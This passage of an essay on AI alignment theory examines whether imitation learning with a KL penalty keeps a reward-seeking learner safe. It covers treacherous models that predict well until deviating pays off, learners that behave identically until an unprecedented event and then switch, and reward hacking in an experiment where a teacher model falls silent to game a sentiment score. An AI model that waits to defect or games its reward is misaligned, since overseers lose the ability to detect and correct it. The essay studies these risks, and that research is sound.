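In 2021, Christiano and Cohen disagreed about a more general version of the comparison in the comments on Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. They called a model "treacherous" if it predicts well until deviating is advantageous, and asked how long such a model is compared with the shortest honest one.

Cohen's best guess was that the honest model is shorter. A treacherous model has to compute both what the human would do and when to deviate from it. Removing the second part should leave a shorter program that is honest.

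Christiano replied that part of a computation can have a longer description than the whole. A short program can generate a long one and then run it. A treacherous model might contain a reasoner that works out a detailed model of the human from a few clues, and that detailed model would be longer than the program that produced it. Cohen could answer that an honest program might use the same reasoning to find the human model. Christiano considered this step crucial and unproven. He thought it was clearly wrong in the limit, "since simple consequentialists would take over simple physics" (a consequentialist is an agent that chooses actions for their results). He thought it was probably wrong for smaller models too, but wanted someone to examine that case more seriously.

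A small difference in length would greatly change a model's prior probability. Christiano said he wouldn't be surprised if, among models of a trillion bits, the honest one needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one. Those 100 bits are one part in ten billion of the program, but they would make the treacherous model's prior probability 2^100, or about 10^30, times that of the honest one. There would also be about 2^100 treacherous models shorter than the honest one, because adding useless bits to a treacherous model produces longer models that behave the same way.

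In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, first argued that treacherous models could have a large advantage only if our universe were especially easy to describe as a simulation run by such beings. In that case, she argued, we would very probably be living in one and would have bigger problems than AI safety. She later withdrew this argument, accepting that a predictor in a position to make important decisions has an unusual location, and that the hypothesis that someone is simulating important decisions explains that location very simply.

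Kosoy then proposed a different prior that would still favour simple laws of physics, but would give every model a large fixed allowance for the rules that connect those laws to the data. Treacherous models could then gain nothing by describing the location more briefly. Christiano worried that unless the designers got every detail right, "there is going to be a gap that an attacker can exploit". Kosoy thought most gaps would be harmless, because beings in a world favoured by a flaw in the prior would tend to share that flaw, and would aim at other worlds that fit it instead of ours.

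### Lengths nobody can compute

All these disputes depend on which of two shortest programs is shorter. Because a computer can approach K only from above, Christiano could in principle support his side by producing a short treacherous model, but Cohen could not refute it by failing to find one. Similarly, the imitator's designers may be able to prove that the contract has at least some probability of going out, without being able to prove that the probability is low.

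The ranking of behaviours also depends on the programming language. In a language where "maximise the sum of rewards" is a one-bit instruction, the last row of the Python table would move to the top.

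## What happens when something searches for these actions?

An imitator that only samples from its own predictions will almost never take an action that it assigns a probability of 2 in a billion. If a million lawyers demanded contracts from the assistant, the chance that it would send even one is about 0.2%. A system that seeks out the action for its high reward can take it every time while diverging from the imitator by about 20 nats.

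Even a crude search can make such an action likely. Suppose a program draws 537 million replies to the lawyer from the imitator and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the reward is highest when the correspondent is satisfied, the program has a 63% chance of sending the contract, which is the chance that at least one of the replies sends it.

### What a penalty does to a small probability

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also selects. The learner maximises its expected reward minus β × KL(learner ‖ imitator), where the coefficient β is the price of one nat. The best policy for this objective is a tilted version of the reference, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Each action's new probability is proportional to

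ξ(a | h) × e^(r(a)/β)

where r(a) is the action's reward. Suppose sending the contract earns a reward of 1, refusing earns 0, and the imitator gives sending a probability of 2^−29.

| β | Factor by which the odds of sending rise | Learner's probability of sending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 47% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 99.3% |

The change is abrupt because the learner trades off a gain of 1 against a penalty of about 20 × β. If the reference gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the learner's probability for it also stays at zero for every β.

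The formula describes the best policy but not how a learner would find it. Common training methods sample actions from the current policy. In a run of 6 million steps, the chance of trying an action of probability 2^−29 even once is about 1%, even if every step offers the opportunity. Such a learner can reach the action only through a series of smaller changes that each raise the reward. A planner with a good model of the world can work out that the action would raise the reward without ever having tried it. Theorem 1 is about planners of this kind. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that systems were still too weak to show the failure in its exact form.

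### Why a plain imitator is probably safe

Cohen and Hutter begin their defence of plain imitation by arguing that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would then accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone. Since training aims to make the imitator indistinguishable from a human, they ask anyone who expects such an outcome to justify every step leading to it.

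One objection is that no human has ever had so much power, so the data contain no evidence about what a person would do with it, just as the representative's emails don't show how she would answer a lawyer. This weakens the claim that the imitation would be easy to tell from a human, at least for someone who can compare it only with the data. But the imitator would first have to gain that power, and a system that acts as people do would be no better at gaining it than people are.

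Two of the arguments Cohen and Hutter reject come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and involve a search inside the imitator. In the first, an imitator has to simulate people who reason from ends to means, so it contains a procedure that reasons this way, and the procedure will find that controlling humanity serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that the procedure only computes a plan. It might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but that doesn't send them, and the imitator uses the result only to predict what a person would type. The imitator also only needs to simulate human reasoning, which they describe as "a bit lazy, pretty high quality".

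The second argument is that an accurate predictor has to decide what to compute next, and the part that decides could pursue its goal of accurate prediction by seizing resources in the outside world. Cohen and Hutter reply that, in this part's experience, its choices have only ever affected a computation. A model in which they affect nothing else fits all of that experience and is much simpler than one in which they also affect the Earth. Since both models fit the data so far, this shows that the second deserves little weight, but not that it deserves none. That is probably enough for the reply to hold if the system acts on its leading models.

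In a November 2025 paper in *AI Magazine*, Cohen and Hutter conclude that regulators can treat imitators differently from long-term planning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible".

### Why the learner pays mostly once

The factor of 2^−29 applies once to a whole series of replies, so a learner that keeps acting strangely doesn't need another 20 nats for each email.

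Suppose a model called Careful has nearly all the weight and sends a document by mistake once in a thousand requests. A switching model with a weight of 2^−29 sends a document every time. Now suppose the learner gets a series of requests from lawyers and sends whatever they ask for.

| Request | Weight of the switching model beforehand | Imitator's probability of sending | Cost in nats | Total so far |
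|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a billion | 0.1% | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 2 in a million | 0.1% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 0.19% | 0.29% | 5.9 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 65% | 65% | 0.4 | 20.1 |
| 5 | 99.95% | 99.95% | 0.0005 | 20.1 |

Each document sent is a thousand times as probable under the switching model as under Careful. After three documents, the switching model is the leading explanation, and the imitator predicts that the next document will be sent. The total levels off at 29 × ln 2, or 20.1 nats, however many requests follow. If the imitator contained only Careful, the total would be 691 nats after a hundred documents.

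If Careful never sent documents by mistake, the learner's 20.1 nats would all come from the first reply. The total is the same in both cases because it depends only on the weight of the switching model. Averages per message can therefore mislead, because 20.1 nats over a hundred requests is only 0.2 nats per request, which looks like close imitation. Cohen and colleagues advise practitioners to consider the total divergence instead of the divergence per token (a word or part of a word).

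### Treating one's own actions as evidence

The updates in that table are wrong because the learner sent the three documents to lawyers, and its choices are not evidence about the representative. If she had sent them herself, it would be reasonable to conclude that she sends documents to lawyers.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this kind of error a self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model of the expert's behaviour correctly learns that whenever the expert opens a box, the prize is inside. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is, so it picks one at random, say the first. If it treats this choice as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in the first box, even though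 the correct probability is still one half.

The remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as *interventions*, which means leaving their probability out of Bayes' rule and updating only on what happens next. It then updates its beliefs when it sees the frog, but not when it opens the box.

They also simulated a gambler who chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If an imitator counts its own plays as the expert's, then each time it plays a machine, the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other, rise by a factor of 6. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of 3. The odds therefore double every time the imitator plays the machine and loses. This imitator settled on a wrong machine in two of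 three runs of twenty rounds. When it instead treated its plays as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three. Six short runs alone would be weak evidence, but the doubling follows from the probabilities.

The imitator that Cohen and colleagues analyse makes this error by design. Its weights depend on every past action, whether the trusted humans or the learner chose it, and their proof relies on this. If the imitator treated the learner's replies as interventions, the switching model's weight would stay at 2 in a billion throughout the table, and every document would carry a penalty of 6.9 nats, as it would with Careful alone. The penalty for a long series of strange actions is therefore low only because of the self-delusion. The penalty for the first strange action doesn't depend on it, and a single leaked contract may be enough to do the damage.

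Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when the observations reveal the hidden facts anyway, as a customer's email may reveal what the customer wants. A lawyer's emails reveal nothing about the representative's character, so the error remains large here. The correction is also hard to learn. The expert has to show what she would have done in situations that the imitator's own actions created, and recorded demonstrations don't contain those situations. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered learning the correction from recordings alone an open problem.

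Self-conditioning can also affect an imitator that nobody is optimising. In 2022, the writer Gwern Branwen imagined that a text predictor might treat its own recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent machine and continue the plot. Cohen and Hutter think this unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, the predictor would be imitating a human author, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. Such an author could at most describe a strategy.

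### Saving the allowance for later

Suppose the designer sets a limit of 30 nats on the learner's total divergence over its whole working life. If the learner spread this evenly over a million emails, it would have 0.00003 nats for each one and would be almost impossible to distinguish from the imitator. But nothing requires it to spread the divergence evenly. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

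total KL = KL up to step t + E[ KL from step t onwards ]

where E is the average over the histories that the learner may have produced by then. A learner that copies the imitator exactly until step t has a first term of zero and still has all 30 nats left.

Cohen and colleagues point out that waiting is therefore a valid strategy if the goal isn't urgent. The learner imitates until some simple unprecedented event occurs, then switches policy and incurs the penalty for doing so. Until then it follows the imitator's policy, so its behavior gives no warning of the switch. The earlier result on simple events implies that an opportunity will eventually come, though perhaps not soon enough to be useful.

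A limit on the average divergence is weaker still. Cohen and colleagues define their divergence for the worst possible sequence of observations, so an event's rarity doesn't reduce its effect on the measure. Engineers usually average over conversations instead. If only one conversation in a thousand contains a lawyer's demand, a learner that diverges by 20 nats there and imitates everywhere else has an average divergence of 0.02 nats. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, part of a widely used library for tuning language models, logs the average over generated replies, where such a change would be easy to miss.

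### Close to the imitator, far from the human

All this matters more because a learner close to the imitator can still be far from the human, even when the human is also close to the imitator. With ordinary distances, two towns that are each within a mile of a third are within two miles of each other. KL divergence has no such limit. Cohen and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that for any ε above zero, the divergences from learner to imitator and from human to imitator can both be at most ε while the divergence from learner to human is infinite.

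Their proof uses a coin. The human's coin never lands heads. The imitator's coin lands heads with probability ε/2 (for ε up to 1), and the learner copies the imitator exactly. With ε = 0.01, heads has a probability of 0.5%, and

- KL(learner ‖ imitator) = 0
- KL(human ‖ imitator) = −ln 0.995 ≈ 0.005 nats
- KL(learner ‖ human) = ∞

Training the imitator makes the second quantity small and the penalty makes the first small, but neither controls the third, which is what the designer cares about. The infinite value overstates the danger in this example, since the learner's coin still lands heads only once in 200 tosses. The proposition shows that the guarantee is missing, but bad behaviour becomes frequent only when something searches for it.

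Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance would not help, because total variation distance depends on how much probability the learner moves but not on where it moves it. If the limit lets the learner move 1%, it can send the contract 1% of the time, even if the reference is the representative herself and she would never send it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit the learner raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its reward, which are the ones the designers were worried about. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability. The problem is that the reference gives zero probability to almost no actions.

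### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the version of Mistral's open language model Mixtral 8x7B that was trained only to predict text. In a dialogue between a teacher and a student, Mixtral played the student and a reinforcement learner played the teacher. Mixtral also served as the base policy that limited the teacher's choices.

After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received this score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. The reward is a plausible but imperfect measure of good teaching, since pleased students may be learning or may just be enjoying flattery.

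The usual penalty, a fixed deduction from the reward for each nat of divergence, didn't work. When the deduction was small, the penalty stopped affecting the learner's behavior once it had found a strategy with a high reward. When the deduction was large enough to prevent this, the learner never learned anything. The researchers therefore built a policy with a fixed allowance for each episode, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. A small trained layer adjusted Mixtral's scores for the next token, and an additional output set how much of the remaining allowance to use on that token. The allowance grew from zero to its full value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps.

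There were three runs with 20 nats and four with 10. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four because its learner earned much less reward than the others. This is defensible if the aim is to study successful optimisation, but it leaves six runs, all with the same reward function.

In all the transcripts shown, the teacher drifts towards saying nothing. When the teacher sends an empty reply, the student tends to send one back, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty replies earn a higher total score because they are short, so more of them fit in an episode. For example, if an empty exchange takes 8 tokens and a friendly one takes 40, an episode has room for 32 empty exchanges, which score 16 in total, or six friendly ones, which score at most 6.

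As in the table of requests, the learner used most of its allowance on the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them. With 20 nats, the learner also changed from double to single line spacing, which made room for more exchanges and again used the allowance only at the start. With 10 nats, it didn't have enough to change the spacing or force the silence, but it still used nearly all of its allowance trying to force the silence, with moderate success.

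They then doubled the episodes to 512 tokens, kept the total allowance the same and trained for another 3 million steps. This halved the permitted divergence per token, yet the proportion of empty replies from the teacher stayed about the same with an allowance of 10 nats and rose with 20. The longer episodes left more time for empty replies after the switch.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of comparisons won by the more heavily optimised teacher. The margins of error are 2 to 5 percentage points.

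| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

More optimisation thus made the teacher both worse and simpler.

### How rare is a silent teacher?

Cohen and colleagues use a short calculation to argue that the learner behaved less like a human than its divergence from Mixtral suggests, which the results don't show directly. If a learner always behaves in a certain way and its divergence from the base model is at most 10 nats, the base model must give that behaviour a probability of at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,026. They find it implausible that as many as one in 22,000 human conversations of this kind have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want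 to bother you." The learner is therefore probably more than 10 nats from the people who wrote the training text, although it is within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has two weak points. First, nobody counted silent teachers in the training data, and text from the web contains scripts and forms with names but no lines. Second, the calculation assumes that the learner nearly always falls silent, which may not be true of the learner with 10 nats, since it had only moderate success. If it falls silent only half the time, a divergence of 10 nats is compatible with a base probability as low as 1 in 2 billion, and the comparison with 22,000 conversations no longer holds.

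Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment supports every part of their argument except the claim that reward-maximising policies are simple. A different classifier might have made long, elaborate flattery the best policy. The experiment tests whether a learner can push an imitator into simple behaviour while diverging little from it. It includes no unprecedented event, so it doesn't test whether new situations reduce the divergence needed.

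In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, a reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. In both cases, something maximises a faulty score while staying within a small distance of a reference. This comparison would explain the teacher's silence without any Bayesian theory. But Cohen and colleagues also predict which behaviour will add little to that distance, namely simple behaviour that continues by itself, and the teacher's silence fits that prediction.

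### Do developers still use the penalty?

Developers use the KL penalty less than they did in 2024, especially where a program can check the answers. Hugging Face's trainer now sets its coefficient to zero by default, and the documentation calls leaving it out common practice. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, also cites common practice as the reason for removing the penalty, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject, and found that a weak penalty or none could work better for mathematics.

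According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference is still common when rewards are learned from human judgements.

Where the penalty remains, it is often weak. *Euston* (2026), on training a model to judge whether mathematical statements are true, uses a coefficient of 0.001 and notes that this leaves the policy substantial freedom to move away from the reference. With that coefficient in the formula above, a gain of 1 in reward would justify 1,000 nats of divergence from the reference. The conversion is rough because training programs rescale rewards and average the penalty over tokens in different ways.

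The reference is not always an imitator of humans. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the learner is penalized for moving away from a recent copy of itself, to keep training stable. Without this penalty, a standard method collapsed when rewards came only at the end of a task.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically resetting the reference to the current policy worked better than weakening the penalty. But if each round of training reaches its best policy, the policy after i rounds is the same as with a fixed reference and the penalty coefficient reduced from β to β/i. In the contract example with β = 0.1, the learner sends the contract once in 24,000 times after the first round, 47% of the time after the second, and more than 99.99% of the time after the third.

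*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested directly whether the penalty prevents exploitation, by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a judge model's scores with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. A stronger judge then assessed the results. At every weight, the learner exploited the first judge's errors in similar ways. This agrees with a 2023 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, in which the penalty brought no measurable improvement according to the more reliable judge. Neither result shows that the penalty failed because of the leftover probability on simple actions. A penalty can also fail because it is too weak, or because ordinary human behaviour already includes what the faulty judge rewards.

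When developers drop the penalty altogether, the 20 nats no longer matter. The imitator then serves only as the starting point, and the probability it leaves for strange actions determines which of them the learner is likely to try.

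## Do trained neural networks behave like the Bayesian ideal?

Trained networks can match a Bayesian mixture very closely in situations their training covers. It is much less clear that they do so in new situations, where the argument about leftover probability applies. Developers adjust a single network until it predicts text well, rather than listing candidate policies and weighting them by length. Cohen and colleagues accept that their test model, Mixtral, is not explicitly Bayesian, but note that its training minimises the divergence a Bayesian would want to minimise. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that networks generalise well because they approximate the preference for short programs, but they don't assume that theorems about this preference hold in practice.

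### Where training produces a mixture

Suppose a developer trains a network on the records of many sales representatives. Half of the representatives behave like Lenient, a quarter like Strict and a quarter like Pliable, and the records don't state which kind of person wrote them. Among the records that begin with a granted discount, 60% come from Lenient representatives, 10% from Strict ones and 30% from Pliable ones. After a granted discount, the prediction with the lowest average log loss is therefore a 70% chance that the representative grants the next request, the same as in the mixture calculated by hand. The proportions in the data act as the prior. The network updates its predictions about a new person based on her record, without changing its parameters.

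Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, argue that predicting the next token on huge, diverse datasets implicitly performs Bayesian inference of this kind. The best direct evidence comes from artificial data, for which researchers can calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on sequences in which the probabilities for each symbol depend on a varying number of earlier symbols. They compared the networks with the optimal Bayesian predictor on 6,000 new sequences of 256 symbols. The largest Transformer (the design behind most language models) and the largest LSTM (an older design) both matched it. They also trained networks on the output of randomly generated computer programs, with limits on program length and running time, as a step towards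 Solomonoff induction. Larger networks predicted this output better too.

The match is less reliable on sequences longer than those used in training. According to *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024), the Transformers in these experiments often did best of all the networks up to the training length, and often worst beyond it. This is probably because they received a code for each symbol's position and had never seen the codes for positions after 256.

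"The sequence has passed 256 symbols" is a very short description of an unprecedented event. An ideal mixture would still mostly predict that the old pattern continues, but the Transformers often just became bad predictors. A different way of encoding positions might fix this failure, but the general difficulty would remain, because the proof that training produces a mixture covers only histories that the training process can generate. It doesn't apply to a lawyer's demand if no representative in the data ever receives one.

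### How far an average can mislead

Even where the training process can generate a history, a network may be close to the mixture on average but far from it in a rare case. Li and Teng (2026) quantify how much this can matter in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*. If a predictor's total divergence from the mixture is at most η bits and the true demonstrator has prior weight w, the predictor's total squared error can exceed the mixture's by an amount on the order of η/w. Under the universal prior, this amount is η × 2^K, which grows exponentially with the demonstrator's complexity K. Averaged over demonstrators in proportion to their prior weights, the excess is at most η × ln 2.

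The proof that the large error can occur uses a history with an unlikely beginning. Suppose the mixture assigns a probability of one in a million to a lawyer demanding a contract, and the limit η on expected divergence is 0.001 bits. Take a predictor that agrees with the mixture except after the demand, when it gives yes and no equal probability at each decision. Each such decision adds at most one bit of divergence if the demand occurs, so at most a millionth of a bit on average. The predictor can therefore do this for 1,000 decisions in a row and stay within the limit.

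The limit also permits the opposite error, where the network gives an action far too little probability. Suppose the mixture gives sending the contract a probability of 2^−29, and the network gives it 10^−300. This difference adds only about two trillionths of a bit to the average loss. A network with a low average loss can therefore give sending the contract far too much probability or practically rule it out.

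Li and Teng's results also suggest a partial remedy. If a developer devotes 1% of the training sequences to a rare kind of case, the bound for those cases depends on that 1% rather than on how rare they were originally. The remedy is partial because the developer has to think of the case first, as with collecting the representative's replies to lawyers.

### Do networks prefer short programs?

For a situation that training has not covered, a network's prediction depends on which functions its design and training method favour. A preference for simple functions would make networks more like the universal mixture. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues looked for this preference in networks that learn Boolean functions, which turn a list of yes-or-no inputs into a yes or a no. They set the networks' parameters at random and studied which functions the networks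 computed. The resulting distribution acts as a prior over functions, and they see a qualitative similarity between its bias towards simplicity and Solomonoff induction.

Learning requires some such bias. With seven inputs there are 128 possible cases and 2^128 possible functions. If all these functions were equally likely, seeing the right answers for 64 cases would leave each of the remaining 64 at fifty-fifty, like the undrawn balls in Sober's urn.

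But having some bias towards simplicity is a weaker property than weighting models by 2^−K. Sterkenburg is sceptical of the analogy because K is uncomputable, and any actual predictor must correspond to some computable measure of description length. In a 2018 work that *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites, he found that no computable approximation can have any of Solomonoff induction's optimality properties. This matters less for Cohen and colleagues than for people who want to use the ideal as a predictor, because a network doesn't have to be optimal to give some weight to switching models.

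*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) raises a related objection. A low prediction loss shows that a network has found statistical regularities, but not that it gives shorter programs more weight. For example, a short program can print the digits of π, so the universal mixture would soon predict them almost perfectly. A predictor that relies on the frequencies of digits and groups of digits would still be right only about one time in ten.

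There is also some evidence that small networks are far from universal. In *Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) found that small Transformers could compress several kinds of data well after training on them, but generally did poorly on kinds they had not seen. They contrast this with large foundation models, which do better on unfamiliar kinds of data. Scale may therefore bring networks closer to the ideal, though compressing unfamiliar data is a different test from predicting what a person would do in an unfamiliar situation.

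### Facts that appear only once

A separate line of work shows, without assuming anything about short programs, that good predictors must give weight to things they have never seen. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) study hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their argument starts from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed, which I. J. Good published in 1953.

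Suppose ten emails each mention one client's birthday. Ada's comes up four times, Ben's three times, and Carla's, Dev's and Ewa's once each. The Good-Turing estimate is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the size of the sample:

3 / 10 = 30%

About 30% of future mentions should concern clients whose birthdays have not come up yet. We can estimate this by hiding each of the ten emails in turn and checking whether the other nine mention the same birthday. They don't for Carla's, Dev's and Ewa's, so three of the ten emails would have mentioned a birthday we hadn't seen.

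Real emails will mention new clients 30% of the time, so a language model that writes sentences of this kind and reproduces the statistics of real emails should too. But it has no information about the new clients' birthdays. If it picks dates at random, each has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so about 29.9% of all its sentences will be false. It could avoid this by mentioning only Ada, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa, but then it would no longer match the statistics of real emails.

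Kalai and Vempala call a model *calibrated* if the statements it produces with a given probability make up the same share of real text as of its own output. For n training facts and with 99% probability over the choice of training data, they prove that

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The last term is above 2 with ten emails, which makes the bound useless, but falls to 0.007 with a million. The third term is a problem for birthdays because it is about 0.82, with only 364 wrong dates for each right one. The theorem suits facts with far more false alternatives, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why.

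*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". When the questions ask for birthdays, and 20% of 100 million training examples are questions that appear only once with an answer, the error rate is at least 18% minus a measure of miscalibration. The paper derives such bounds by comparing generating statements with judging whether they are valid. A model that generates only valid statements could also be used to test whether a statement is valid, so if no pattern in the data separates true birthdays from false ones, the model must also make errors when it generates them.

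Prediction training tends to produce calibration. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the outputs that it considers more likely than some threshold, scaling those probabilities up or down together would lower its loss, so training should already have made that change. Calibration histograms for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions are consistent with this, showing good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. The model before reinforcement learning is purely predictive, which is the kind Cohen and colleagues worry about as a base policy.

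Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This slower rise is consistent with the bound because miscalibration also increased.

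They then fine-tuned small T5 and GPT-2 language models on invented biographies. In one T5 run, where about 28% of the facts appeared once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made the model less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition reduced them by 8–10%. The models were small and the data artificial, but the results support the claim that calibration leads a model to make more false statements.

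Hallucination may not depend on calibration. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. In Kalai and Vempala's framework, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates hallucinates with high probability, calibrated or not. More training data doesn't remove the hallucinations if the model still innovates.

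### Unseen facts and unseen actions

A false birthday resembles an action that the representative would never take. In both cases the predictor has to reserve probability for something new but lacks the information to identify which new thing is right, so it gives some of that probability to things that never happen. Hallucination in trained models is therefore evidence for one part of the argument about imitators.

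The analogy is limited because the Good-Turing estimate concerns how often new things turn up in ordinary sampling. Suppose the representative has received 1,000 requests, and four were each the only one of their kind. The estimate is that about 0.4% of future requests will be of a new kind. This helps predict how soon something like the lawyer's demand will arrive, but it gives no probability for the representative's reply.

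Calibration hardly constrains the reply either, since it averages over all requests. If the imitator gives a 50% chance that she complies with each new kind of request and she always refuses, the error affects only 0.2% of the total probability. But when a reward-seeking learner waits for a new kind of request, or brings one about, the imitator gives compliance a 50% chance.

The theorems also concern facts that no rule connects to the data. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* appeared in 1977, which a model can learn only by encountering it. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic facts, such as which of two numbers is larger. As Das and Srivastava put it, the theorems assume that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true given the training data.

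That assumption is far too strong for the lawyer's demand. Her refusal would follow partly from her character, her employer's rules and ordinary professional habits, which a model can learn from other people's emails. A good model should therefore predict her reply much better than a stranger's birthday. The hallucination bounds don't give a minimum for the remaining error, so any minimum has to come from the switching-model argument.

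### Networks that become too sure

Some networks trained on demonstrations show the opposite of Bayesian caution. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studies policies for simulated robots. For each situation, a network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve over possible movements. A wide curve means many movements are plausible. Training adjusts both numbers to make the expert's movements as probable as possible.

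The curve had a sensible width near the demonstrations but was narrower away from them, and it kept narrowing there as training went on. The network ended up giving almost all its probability to a small range of expert actions in situations where it had no data. Rudner and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that measures only how well the network fits the demonstrations, so its predictions elsewhere are a side effect of that fit.

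The narrow curve matters because a learner that departs from it incurs a large KL penalty. For two bell curves of equal width, the penalty is the squared distance between their centres divided by twice the variance. At a distance of 1, the penalty is 0.5 nats if the variance is 1 and 50 nats if the variance is 0.01. The second figure is well above the 20-nat penalty for a 29-bit switch under the Bayesian ideal.

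Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a *Gaussian process*, a Bayesian model that treats the expert's policy as an unknown function whose values in similar situations are related. The data determine the prediction near a demonstration but have less influence further away, where the prediction returns to the broad uncertainty of the prior.

One experiment tested whether the width made the difference by comparing policies whose action distributions had the same centres but different widths. The task was to open a door with a simulated five-fingered hand, given 25 demonstrations. Following the centres alone would succeed about 80% of the time. After further reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the learner succeeded almost every time when the widths came from the Gaussian process. When they came from neural networks, its success rate reached at most 20% and then fell. Combining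 several networks didn't solve the problem.

The networks in all these experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01, and that didn't solve the problem either. The learner needed a reference with low variance near the demonstrations and high variance elsewhere, and a minimum that is the same everywhere doesn't create that difference.

Rudner and colleagues wanted this uncertainty because it lets a learner explore and find better movements than the expert's. Cohen and colleagues fear the same freedom when the reward is faulty. The experiments support half of Cohen and colleagues' argument, since a learner does exploit the freedom that an uncertain reference allows, but they count against the assumption that a trained network will be uncertain enough to allow it.

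But overconfidence doesn't make the learner safe. If a network has no relevant data but is nearly certain how the representative would reply to a lawyer, it may be nearly certain that she sends the contract. The penalty would then keep the learner close to that guess. It is also uncertain how far these results apply to language models, which learn from far more varied data and, unlike a single bell curve, can give high probability to two very different replies at once.

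### What networks fall back on

In a 2023 study, *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably*, Katie Kang and colleagues found that networks' outputs often drift towards a constant prediction as inputs become less like the training data. This prediction is close to the best one possible without seeing the input, which for a classifier means the overall frequencies of the labels in the training data. The pattern appeared across several datasets, network designs and loss functions, so the collapse that Rudner and colleagues found is not universal.

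An imitator that behaved like this would answer the lawyer as it answers the average request. Like Laplace's rule with a single count for all requests, it would assign a probability of about 75% to sending the contract. This behaviour is simple in one sense, because a program that ignores the input can be short. But the Bayesian ideal gives simple behaviour only a small remaining probability, whereas reverting to the average changes the main prediction and can be much more dangerous.

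The default answer may also depend more on training than on simplicity. In a 2024 study of language models, another team led by Kang found that answers to unfamiliar questions resembled the answers developers had supplied for such questions during fine-tuning. If those answers were "I don't know", the models tended to give that answer too.

Repetition fits the Bayesian prediction better, since copying the latest message is among the shortest policies. *From Loops to Oops* (Maor Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that language models fall back on three behaviours when uncertain: repeating the same text, producing degenerate text, and hallucinating. Models with more parameters or more training moved from repetition towards hallucination. But within a single long output, even the best models tested shifted towards repetition as their uncertainty grew.

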